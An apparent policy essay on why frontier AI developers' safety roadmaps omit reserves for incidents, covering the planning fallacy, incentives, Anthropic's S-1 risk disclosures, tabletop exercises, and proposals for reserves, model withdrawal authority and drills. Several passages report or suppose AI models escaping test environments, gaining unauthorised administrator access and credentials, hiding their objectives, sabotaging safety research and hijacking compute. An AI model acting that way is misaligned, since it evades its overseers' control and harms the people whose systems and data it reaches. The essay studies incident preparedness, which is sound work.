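These industries had long records of accidents to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often start from how frequently a part has failed, while AI developers usually have to rely on expert judgement. If Clarke is right, this lack of failure data makes AI response plans especially likely to be fantasy documents. Developers have some experience of computer intrusions and of withdrawing faulty models, so those parts of their plans deserve more trust than the parts about a model that escapes human control.

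Developers also have far less outside supervision. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. No American agency keeps inspectors at AI companies, and developers don't need a licence that they could lose after a bad drill. The EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. Without inspectors, the other rules are much less effective, as BP's plan showed.

Models also change much faster than reactors. A nuclear operator can rehearse every two years because the plant will be largely the same next time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A five-year accident history would mostly cover models that nobody uses any more. AI exercises would need to be more frequent and to focus on what outlasts a model, such as the response team, the contacts and the authority to stop.

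Mengesha adds that more severe harm and shorter response times leave less room to learn from mistakes, which is how older industries built up their skills. Waiting for AI's version of Three Mile Island to prompt better rules would be reckless, but rules written before then will rest on little evidence, and some will turn out to be wrong.

AI incidents are also harder to define. A reactor has a fixed location and a known way of failing, so planners can mark out an emergency zone around it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of harm wherever it has users. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company but then fails to improve itself, which would be hard to place on any existing scale. Waymo could take its cars off freeways and keep them on streets because the boundary between the two is clear, but a developer that wants to block dangerous biology has to find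 a boundary within legitimate medical research.

Finally, some AI incidents involve an adversary. The Frontier Model Forum points out that industries such as aviation concentrate on unintentional failures, while AI frameworks give more attention to deliberate misuse. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC concluded that its basis for emergency planning was still valid, because a release of radiation would have the same consequences whether terrorists or an accident caused it. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, because a developer can withdraw and repair a faulty model, but thieves who have copied the weights can keep using the model and change their methods as the defences improve.

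## Why planners leave incidents out

Nuclear operators, oil companies and banks mostly began setting resources aside because laws passed after disasters required it. Frontier developers have faced much less legal pressure, but after the events of 2026 they had their own reasons to prepare. Their published plans still leave incidents out, and the remedy depends on the reason. Better forecasting would help a company that has misjudged its schedule, but not one that knows the risk and thinks it can't slow down. A company with a secret reserve may need no remedy, except perhaps more openness.

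### Optimistic schedules

People commit the planning fallacy when they trust that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named it in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on Canadian university students. They telephoned 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three completion dates. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

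| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, almost two-thirds longer than their best estimate. That average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

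More than half the students missed even their worst-case date, which suggests that asking a team for its worst case is not a reliable way to size a reserve. The worst-case dates were wrong by about 23 days on average, much the same as the best estimates, because some students were now far too pessimistic.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, only 3% were about what might get in the way, and 1% were about past problems. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame outside causes that were temporary and specific to that project.

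A safety team that plans this way would list the steps towards each goal and treat every past incident as a one-off. The team would usually be right that the incident had an unusual cause. For example, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. But the next incident will probably have an unusual cause as well.

The evidence suggests that teams at companies underestimate how long their work will take, as students do, even though team members might correct one another's mistakes. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study of engineers at power stations, who consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls would take. *Backward planning*, a later set of experiments on how people predict completion times, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

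The causes are less settled. A 2010 review by Buehler and two colleagues covers the bias's cognitive, motivational and social origins. The social origins matter for a public roadmap. In a 1994 study, students were just as optimistic when they knew that researchers would check their accuracy, which suggested that they weren't merely trying to look good. But they were still giving their predictions to a researcher, and in a later experiment, people who made predictions anonymously showed no bias. A company doesn't have that anonymity when it publishes a roadmap under its own name for customers and critics to read.

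Anthropic's record is some evidence against the explanation. Of the five goals that left its roadmap by October 2026, the company finished three early and postponed part of only one. However, a developer can meet its public dates and still have misjudged its private schedule. Something similar happened in the experiments, where 81% of students whose assignments had an outside deadline met it, but only 39% finished by the earlier date they had predicted.

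The bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction. A developer could do the same in an afternoon by using its list of past incidents to plan its next roadmap. If it still plans without a reserve after several bad months, it probably has other reasons too. An outsider's forecast might help, but it could be too pessimistic, because students overestimated how long other people would take.

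### Benefits that go to other people

Mengesha blames developers' incentives. A developer that can respond well to an incident benefits its users, its competitors and the public, but it bears the expense of slowing development, limiting a release or paying people to stand by. Its profits depend more on speed and market share, so it spends less on preparation than would be best for everyone and would like other companies to pay instead.

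Besides standby capacity, developers have to fund the work of going through scenarios and deciding which signs should lead to action. Signs that are too sensitive cause false alarms, which damage the team's credibility and lead managers to push for looser rules, while signs that aren't sensitive enough let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha adds that a warning system without steady funding decays into occasional check-ins and then looks like a poor use of money.

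He supports the argument with experiments on climate tipping points, in which players decide how much to pay to avoid a shared disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2014 that cooperation breaks down when players are too uncertain about where the tipping point is.

Suppose ten players can each pay into a fund, and every player loses €30 if the fund falls short of a danger point. If everyone knows the danger point is €100, each pays €10, because a player who kept the €10 would lose €30. But if the danger point could be anywhere between €50 and €150, with every amount equally likely, keeping €10 raises the chance of disaster by at most ten percentage points, which costs that player at most €3 on average. Each player does better by keeping the money, so the fund stays empty and everyone loses €30, although the group could have removed the danger for €15 each.

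Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when players are unsure either where the danger point is or what crossing it would do. In their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found this effect only for uncertainty about location. Players who knew where the danger point was mostly cooperated, even when they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. In the 2014 experiment, cooperation often returned once the range of possible danger points was narrow enough. Better tests for dangerous abilities might therefore make developers more willing to invest, even if nobody changed the rules.

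The comparison has limits, because frontier developers have much more reason to trust each other than strangers in a laboratory experiment do. There are only a few of them, they deal with one another for years, and several already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum.

A reserve also benefits the company that holds it. OpenAI lost research time after the Hugging Face break-in, and spare capacity would have reduced that loss. Mengesha's argument is therefore better at explaining what kind of preparation developers neglect. If it is right, developers would prepare fairly well for incidents that hurt their own business and poorly for the parts of a response that mainly help outsiders. OpenAI fits this pattern. It has staff on call and can return its customers to an earlier model, but its first warning to the Australian government went to a public mailbox. That is only one case,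 and using the mailbox may have been a simple mistake.

### The cost of an idle reserve

A developer might want a reserve and still not hold one because its competitors don't. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety engineers, and one keeps ten free for emergencies. If an incident has a 24% chance of happening during an 18-month plan, as in the earlier invented example, about three in four plans pass without one. In those, the company with the reserve gets less done than its competitor. If its models can't be sold until their safeguards are ready, it also releases them later.

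Anthropic described this pressure in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI developers, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI automate AI research. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also finds that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the need to develop the best models could conflict with its safety practices.

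If competition is the main reason, companies outside the leading group should find it easier to promise a reserve. NVIDIA's drills and Z.ai's duty roster fit that prediction. Cohere and Naver don't fit it, because SaferAI gave both 0% for escalation after an incident even though it also places them outside the leading group. Twelve companies are too few to show a clear pattern.

Lack of money is a poor explanation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, and keeping ten engineers free at $1 million a year each would use less than 0.01% of that annually. Skilled people are harder to replace. Computing capacity is scarcer still, and an executive who is short of chips will not want to leave any idle. Mills reports that Anthropic has underestimated its computing needs before. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports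 that the company warned in the filing that it might be unable to train competitive models if it failed to get enough capacity or to direct it well.

Competition is least convincing as an explanation for why developers leave out small preparations. Naming an incident commander, finding the right official in each government and holding one drill a year would take a few people a few days, which wouldn't make any developer lose a race. Competition doesn't always determine expensive decisions either, since OpenAI paused its largest training run in August while its rivals were free to continue.

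### The risk of putting it in writing

If a developer writes that an accident is likely and it then happens, a victim's lawyer could use the document to help show that the company knew of the danger. If the document also promises a response, the lawyer can point to any part of the promise that the company didn't keep. In California, the state can also seek a penalty if the broken promise was in the company's official framework. Customers might read the same document and buy from a competitor that sounds more confident.

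Another motive for staying vague, according to Mengesha, is that avoiding commitments gives a company more bargaining power with regulators and competitors and leaves its managers free to decide. Managers will tend to resist written triggers that limit that freedom.

If companies mainly fear naming their failures, one would expect them to name them only where doing so protects them legally. Anthropic's share offering provides a test. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which includes a section on what could go wrong, called the risk factors. Investors can sue if the company leaves out an important risk, so naming a danger gives it some protection. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, a week after it last updated its roadmap.

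Anthropic used that protection heavily. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

Some of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's SEC filing concern things that had already gone wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got round them. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to the article, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond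 their assigned tasks.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on insurance in which Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole industry could cover. The company also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Critics still think the filing is too mild. In September The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as harm to its business, such as regulation, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. That was about half right, since Anthropic did write about threats to humanity but presented them as concerns that people inside and outside the company had raised. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on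 AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing told the public little about the risks to everyone else. The rules for such filings exist to protect shareholders, so this focus is roughly what one would expect.

### The same dangers, a week apart

The table sets the dangers that Anthropic described to investors beside the goals in its roadmap.

| Danger | Warning to investors | Goal in the roadmap |
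|---|---|---|
| People get round the safeguards | They have done so before and may do so again | Automate the investigation of attacks by 1 January 2027 |
| Models become harder to assess | Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may decline | No dated goal since October |
| Models misbehave while doing Anthropic's research | They could undermine safety research or introduce weaknesses into later models | Keep central records and have AI analyse them by 1 January 2027 |
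| Models improve faster than safety measures | Safety incidents could become more likely | Publish policy options on the pace of AI, or explain why not, by 15 January 2027 |
| Another developer has a serious incident | Public backlash and new rules could hurt Anthropic's business | None |
| An incident costs more than insurers can pay | The insurance industry may lack the capacity | None |

Any goals in the roadmap are about preventing or detecting the danger. Anthropic doesn't explain there how it would change staff assignments and deadlines if the danger arose anyway.

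The second row is the most worrying. If Anthropic can no longer measure how well its models are aligned, its evaluations have failed. It told investors this might happen because models are getting better at concealing their objectives or behaviour. In the roadmap, Anthropic still describes its alignment tests and monitoring as good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low. That passage dates from February, so bad news in the eight months since may explain part of the difference.

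Anthropic admits in the roadmap that it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers, but it also writes that it hopes and expects to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule". On 19 October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to its main security goal, but kept the July deadline. Either the schedule already had some slack, or the company made the goal more ambitious without adding any.

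Anthropic's S-1 names serious incidents, so the company almost certainly didn't leave them out of its roadmap because it hadn't thought of them. Fear of naming them in public doesn't explain the omission on its own either, since customers, journalists and lawyers can all read the filing.

Fear of legal trouble could still discourage a company from publishing a reserve. Warning investors that something "may" happen doesn't commit the company to doing anything about it, but if it announced that it would keep ten engineers free, outsiders could check whether it did. This would explain why Anthropic named so many dangers and published no reserve for them. It doesn't explain why Anthropic publishes dated safety goals, which outsiders can also check. The missing reserve also isn't strong evidence on its own, because the commission's staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their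 risk factors.

The contrast also looks like the planning fallacy, which Buehler and colleagues describe as a mixture of pessimism about projects in general and optimism about the one at hand. Anthropic was pessimistic about AI safety in the filing and confident about its own dates in the roadmap. But a company's documents can reflect different people's views. Lawyers probably had a large part in the filing and safety staff in the roadmap, and each group would have written to suit its document's purpose.

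### Plans that outsiders can't see

Perhaps developers do keep a reserve for incidents but don't make it public. Anthropic says it removes parts of its published roadmap to protect valuable technical information and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. Both reasons are sensible, since even knowing how many people are on duty on a Sunday night could help an attacker.

Anthropic kept its public dates over the summer while it dealt with the test break-ins. It may have had a hidden reserve, or it may have taken people from projects that outsiders can't see.

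Secrecy is a better explanation for leaving out the details of a reserve than for not saying whether one exists. Z.ai, NVIDIA and, in its older policy, Anthropic have mentioned drills or exercises in public. The full roadmap also goes to every full-time employee, so the company doesn't restrict its contents to a handful of people.

### Catastrophes with no recovery

A better defence of the published plans is that prevention deserves most of the effort. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, a well-staffed recovery team would be of little use. Some smaller losses are also permanent. A company can't retrieve model weights once thieves have copied them, which is a good reason for Anthropic's roadmap to give so much attention to security. A recovery plan could even do harm if it made managers more willing to release a dangerous model.

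Mengesha agrees that prevention comes first when the danger is existential, and that societies probably spend too little on it. He disagrees about where additional effort should go, given that some prevention will fail. If a developer faces 100 separate dangers and has a 99% chance of preventing each one, its chance of preventing all of them is about 37%.

An extra month of work can do more good when spent on response than on prevention, even if the worst danger is one that no response could fix. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance of a permanent catastrophe that would do a million units of harm, and a 24% chance of an ordinary incident that would do 100. The expected harm (chance multiplied by damage) is 1,000 units for the catastrophe and 24 for the incident, so prevention should get most of the budget. But if another month of prevention would cut the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth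 of its current level, it would save 10 units. If the same month spent on drills would halve the damage from the ordinary incident, it would save 12. These savings are close enough that small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer. If the month of prevention were twice as effective, it would save 20 units and be the better choice.

Response and prevention also overlap. A quick response can keep an incident from becoming a catastrophe. For example, if a model leaves its test environment, a quick response can stop it before it copies itself elsewhere. The same people often do both jobs, so when an incident happens and nobody is free, managers take engineers off prevention. A developer that cared only about preventing the worst outcome would still want a reserve, so that incidents don't interrupt prevention work.

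This reasoning also probably didn't shape the plans. A company that relied on prevention would want a firm rule for stopping when its safeguards weren't ready, but several developers have loosened such rules. Nearly all the incidents of 2026 were recoverable, so the argument about permanent catastrophes doesn't apply to the events most likely to disrupt a roadmap.

### Targets and forecasts

Anthropic wants its public dates to act as a "forcing function". On this view, a date is a target rather than a forecast of when the work will most likely be finished. Leaving out incidents would then be no more dishonest than a runner setting a target time that assumes good weather.

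The student experiments give this some support. In one, assignments were due in 12.9 days on average, and students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times were closely correlated with the deadlines (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with their predictions (0.23). Outside deadlines seem to help people finish work, and people might get less done when a deadline has obvious slack.

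But Anthropic also uses the roadmap as a forecast. It expects to have met most of the goals before AI can automate large research teams, and it wants the document to show policymakers and customers where safety practices are heading. Readers who rely on it for this need to know how likely Anthropic is to meet its dates. A company could publish a more cautious forecast alongside a tight target without losing the pressure that the target creates.

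### What would tell the explanations apart

Safety staff's private forecasts would show whether a public date is optimistic or deliberately set early to push people. If staff privately expect to finish in March and the public date is January, the date is there to push them. If they also expect January and have allowed no time for interruptions, they are too optimistic. The nearest public evidence is the confidence levels that Anthropic attached to its earlier goals, and it gives some support to both explanations. Anthropic had moderate confidence in two of the goals, which shows that it knew they were demanding. But none of its doubts were about an emergency, just as the students hardly mentioned what might get in the way.

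Mengesha's argument and the argument from competition are harder to separate, because both lead to a plan that sets little aside for an incident. Their predictions would differ if a regulator made every developer hold the same reserve. Companies that had left it out only because of their rivals should then accept the rule fairly easily and use the reserve well, while those that had left it out because the benefits go to others would still do as little as they could for outsiders.

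Public documents can't show whether a developer has no reserve for incidents or has one it keeps secret. To find out, someone with access would have to check staff schedules from before an incident to see whether anyone was free. The evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to embed in the company might be able to do this, if their access covers staff allocation as well as model behavior.

The best explanation probably also depends on which preparation is missing. Competition could plausibly explain why a company doesn't keep chips idle or senior engineers free. But a drill takes so little time from other work that neither competition nor the case for prevention is a good reason for not holding one. When preparations that take little time seem to be missing, it is more likely that the company has made them without telling anyone, or that nobody had the job of making them.

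## What a plan that expects incidents would contain

Anyone assigned to prepare for incidents could build on existing work. Researchers have published advice on responding to AI incidents since 2023, and governments and think tanks have held exercises that show where responses tend to stall. Little of this work addresses developers' schedules, so fitting it into a dated roadmap takes some extra calculation.

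### Advice since 2023

O'Brien and colleagues published an early framework in 2023, with four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. They advise developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model in an emergency, and to exempt such emergencies from any promise to keep the service running. Without that exemption, a developer may come under pressure to restore a dangerous model early. They also recommend estimating the cost of refunds before the model is released, so that the expense doesn't deter anyone from withdrawing it.

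Chinese emergency law also has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare safety frameworks with these phases and find that the frameworks fit the first two. The researchers favour that emphasis, saying they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. But Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 cover all four phases for generative AI services, define four severity levels and call on companies to assess their own response after an incident.

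For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. Their lower ranking for importance may help explain why companies neglect them. The findings call for some caution because Gekker and two co-authors work for a company that sells security testing, although the ranking came from the experts they consulted.

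Under Mengesha's proposed registry, a company would put up a bond or an insurance policy and forfeit it if one of its own triggers occurred and it failed to act. Regulators could reward better plans with lighter supervision or access to government contracts. A company with a bond at stake has a reason to set its triggers so high that they never apply, so Mengesha would have the registry review each filing for gaps.

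His registry also offers a compromise for developers who worry that a published plan would help attackers. The library of scenarios could be public, while only the authority and the organisations involved would see the responses. A developer could do something similar on its own by publishing the size of its reserve and the result of its last drill. It could keep its alert thresholds private, because an attacker who knows that 200 suspicious requests set off an alarm will stop at 199.

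### What the exercises found

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a cyber incident involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

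In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas praised the first exercise but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to work on, and that it would be more useful to ask what each organisation needs to know but doesn't. A developer could apply this by listing, for example, exactly which technical details it would give a bank if criminals had used its model to attack that bank.

The research organisation RAND has tested a harder scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game for ten to 16 players, who act as the president's senior security advisers. The players first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learn that it came from AI agents that nobody controls.

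The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they badly wanted to know the source of the attack. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and indicated that the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. A developer could help by keeping records that let it determine within hours whether its own model took part in an attack.

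*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) describes a similar game that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, to carry out cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

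Other exercises have covered different dangers. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one built around ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer may have lost control of a system. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND game about biological threats. The game led to proposals for better disease surveillance and early warning.

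Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) reported in October that AI companies were also preparing for the aftermath of a major incident. Raw Story's summary of that article, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), says leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them. The disaster they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack on something like banking or the internet. But rehearsing for a public and political backlash doesn't test whether engineers can find a fault, or whether customers can move to an older model.

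Governments aren't obviously better prepared than developers. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report on Britain's readiness, in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the risk of major AI incidents was growing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises.

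A game can expose an undefined threshold or a missing phone number, but it can't show how often a real plan would work, because the organisers write the crisis and the players know it will end within hours. In the published accounts, players mostly decide whom to blame, whom to tell and what to restrict. In a developer's own drill, they should also decide which planned work will stop while people deal with the crisis.

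### Time that nobody has promised

The earlier invented record of three incidents in 18 developer-years led to a reserve of eight weeks in an 18-month plan. A team can easily hold those weeks by promising 70 weeks of work in a 78-week plan and listing another eight weeks of useful work without a date. If nothing goes wrong, the team does the undated work. Nobody sits idle, so this reserve loses much less working time than keeping engineers free.

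The eight-week reserve needs a rule for when it can be used, or ordinary delays will use it up. For example, the head of safety could draw on it only after declaring an incident in writing, and would log each week used. Once the eight weeks run out, the company would either delay its next release until the safety work caught up or drop goals in an order that managers had agreed beforehand. The idea comes from Google's error budgets and banks' capital buffers.

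Managers will also want to know when they can release the reserve. The chance of an incident falls as the plan goes on, because less time remains for one to happen. On the same invented record, the chance of an incident in the year remaining after month six is about 17%. A planner who wanted only an 80% chance of finishing on time could therefore release all eight weeks then, but would have no reserve if an incident came in month seven. A planner who wanted a 90% chance would keep the reserve until about month 11, which seems wiser for safety work.

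### Money and insurance

Insurance can pay for part of an incident, but there isn't much of it for the worst cases. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that California treats as catastrophic. In November, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies.

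Specialist AI insurers, such as AIUC, now sell cover to companies that use AI agents. That doesn't solve the problem for frontier developers, whose models could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover those losses.

A developer therefore needs its own fund for the costs it can predict, mainly refunds, outside investigators and help for victims. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that individual subscribers might get credit towards future use, while businesses might get money for losses caused by the restriction.

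Insurance could still be useful for the inspection that comes with it. An insurer that had to pay for a developer's slow response to an incident would have good reason to watch the developer run a drill before setting the premium.

### People on call

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so a developer needs at least five people working 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays. A large company probably already has such a desk for ordinary security. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building on existing staff and procedures like these rather than creating a separate system for AI.

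The desk also needs specialists on call at all hours. If six safety engineers take turns, each is on call one week in six. If the engineer on call gets half as much planned work done that week, the team loses half a person's work over the year, or 5% for a team of ten. A roadmap that counts all ten as fully available therefore includes more work than the team can do.

Too many false alarms can ruin this arrangement, because people tire of them and start to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low alert threshold for mild steps such as filtering outputs and a high one for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction for AI that has escaped human control. Automatic circuit breakers should act at once if the escape was an accident, but people should escalate in steps if the AI is working against its operators.

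### Who may withdraw a model

In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, and by five o'clock the night team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are both asleep. The team leader checks the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power.

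The team leader could act because the company had settled the question in advance. To find out what else it should settle, a developer could use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other dangerous industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains the steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then map who controls what. For each action, such as shutting down a model, they ask four questions about how it could be unsafe, and then look for the causes.

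| Question | Applied to a shutdown |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | The model keeps doing harm |
| What if someone takes it when they shouldn't? | Customers lose a safe service |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | Staff hesitate until the damage is done |
| What if it lasts for the wrong length of time? | The model stays off long after the repair |

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind past outages. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work took little staff time, but the evidence is a single company's account of its own software.

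Judging by the table, a developer needs two kinds of authority. One named person, with deputies to cover every hour of the week, should be able to withdraw a model without anyone else's approval. Others should be able to overrule that person, because an unnecessary or overlong shutdown also does harm. Overruling should be harder than withdrawing, so the company could require a written reason and signatures from both the chief executive and a board member with no role in sales. It could also review every withdrawal daily so that no model stays off by default.

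### A fallback that customers have tried

The most serious objection to withdrawing a model quickly is the harm to customers who depend on it, such as a hospital that uses it to sort emergency calls. An agreed fallback reduces that harm. But O'Brien and colleagues note that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be better to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

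Leaving the newest model running for a short list of essential customers can also be risky. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company decides against this because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts. It instead cuts everyone off and helps the essential customers switch first.

Computing capacity is a smaller obstacle than it looks. An older model that usually serves a tenth of customers would need far more chips to serve everyone, but withdrawing the newer model frees the chips it was using. The main constraint is how quickly engineers can load the older model onto those chips. A developer could measure this by moving 1% of its traffic to the older model for an hour each month, and all of it once a year on a quiet Sunday. The tests would also show customers whether their own products still worked.

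The older model must also be free of the fault. Gekker and colleagues write about returning to "known-safe" checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. A developer has to test checkpoints to find out which ones are safe, and should do so before an emergency.

### Restarting, rehearsing and reporting

Companies are under most pressure to restart when they know least about what went wrong, so they should write their conditions beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar if the model has shown that it can fail catastrophically. A developer could turn that into four conditions:

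- Investigators know the cause, or can show that the repair works whatever the cause was.
- The original attack and new variations on it fail against the repaired model.
- Monitoring would now catch the same attack within a stated time.
- Testers from outside the company agree.

The company should also decide what to do if it can't meet them, which may mean retiring the model for good.

Drills needn't take long. HAIWIRE is a free exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and then a series of random complications. According to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a small group can finish a game in as little as twenty minutes. A safety team could play every month and hold a full live drill twice a year. At least one of the live drills should start on a weekend with the chief executive out of reach.

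After a real incident, the developer should publish a review. O'Brien and colleagues want reviews to explain the root cause and why earlier risk assessments missed it. To help with roadmaps, a review should also state how many weeks each stage took, which people were taken off other work, and every date that moved. A few such reviews would let planners replace the invented numbers used here with real ones.

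Good preparation shouldn't excuse weaker prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) pairs emergency planning with a call for stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. A firmer protection would be a rule that managers give no credit for a response plan when judging whether a model is safe enough to release, until the company has shown in a live drill that the plan works. For irreversible harm, they should give the plan no credit at all.

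### An 18-month plan hit in month seven

Suppose ten safety engineers work through five goals in order over 78 weeks. At 2 a.m. on the first day of week 27, a monitoring system detects criminals using the company's newest model to break into payment companies. The whole team spends eight weeks responding. The table shows who makes the main decisions if the company has reserves and if it doesn't.

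| When | Decision | With reserves | Without reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Block the criminals' accounts | The duty engineer acts at once under standing rules | An engineer acts after finding a manager who is awake |
| First day | Withdraw the model | The named officer moves customers to the older model by 6 a.m. | Executives meet at 10 a.m. to choose between leaving the model on and cutting everyone off |
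| First week | Find people for the response | The head of safety draws on the eight undated weeks | Managers argue over whose project should stop |
| First week | Overrule the withdrawal, if it was a mistake | The chief executive and a board member must both sign | Nobody is sure who can |
| First month | Restart | The officer applies the written conditions | Executives decide while large customers threaten to leave |

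On the first day, the company with reserves also sends the payment companies technical details of the attack, using contacts from its last drill. If it follows the EU's code of practice and the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, its lawyers have five days to send a first report. In the third week, outside testers get past the first repair. The second repair holds in the fifth week, and customers return in stages over the next three.

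The fallback saves a lot of money. If the newest model brings in $20 million a week and customers who move to the older one get a quarter of their fees back, refunds over eight weeks come to $40 million. Without an older model to offer, the company would have to refund the full $160 million, and executives would be much more tempted to leave the dangerous model running. A $50 million fund would cover the $40 million in refunds and leave $10 million for investigators and victims.

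As the next table shows, the plan with reserves sets each public date in the roadmap eight weeks after the team's internal target and promises only the first stage of the last goal.

| Goal | Weeks of work | Promised without reserve | Promised with reserve | Finished after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 18 | Week 18 | Week 26 | Week 18 |
| Linking accounts that belong to the same attacker | 16 | Week 34 | Week 42 | Week 42 |
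| Tests for models that hide their abilities | 16 | Week 50 | Week 58 | Week 58 |
| Secure environments for testing | 14 | Week 64 | Week 72 | Week 72 |
| Central training records, first stage | 6 | No separate date | Week 78 | Week 78 |
| Central training records, complete | 14 (including the first stage) | Week 78 | No date | Week 86 |

Without a reserve, the company misses four of its five dates by eight weeks each. A single eight-week reserve before those four dates would let it meet all five, because the same delay causes every miss. If the company put the reserve only at the end, it would meet its final date but miss three earlier ones.

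In both plans, the engineers work at the same speed and the training records are complete in week 86. The reserve matters because other people rely on the dates. Suppose the company wants to release a new model in week 66 and needs the secure test environments first. Without a reserve, it learns in the middle of an emergency that the environments will be ready six weeks too late for the release. It then has to delay the model or test it in an environment it doesn't trust. With a reserve, it would have set the release for week 74 and could have brought it forward if no incident had happened.

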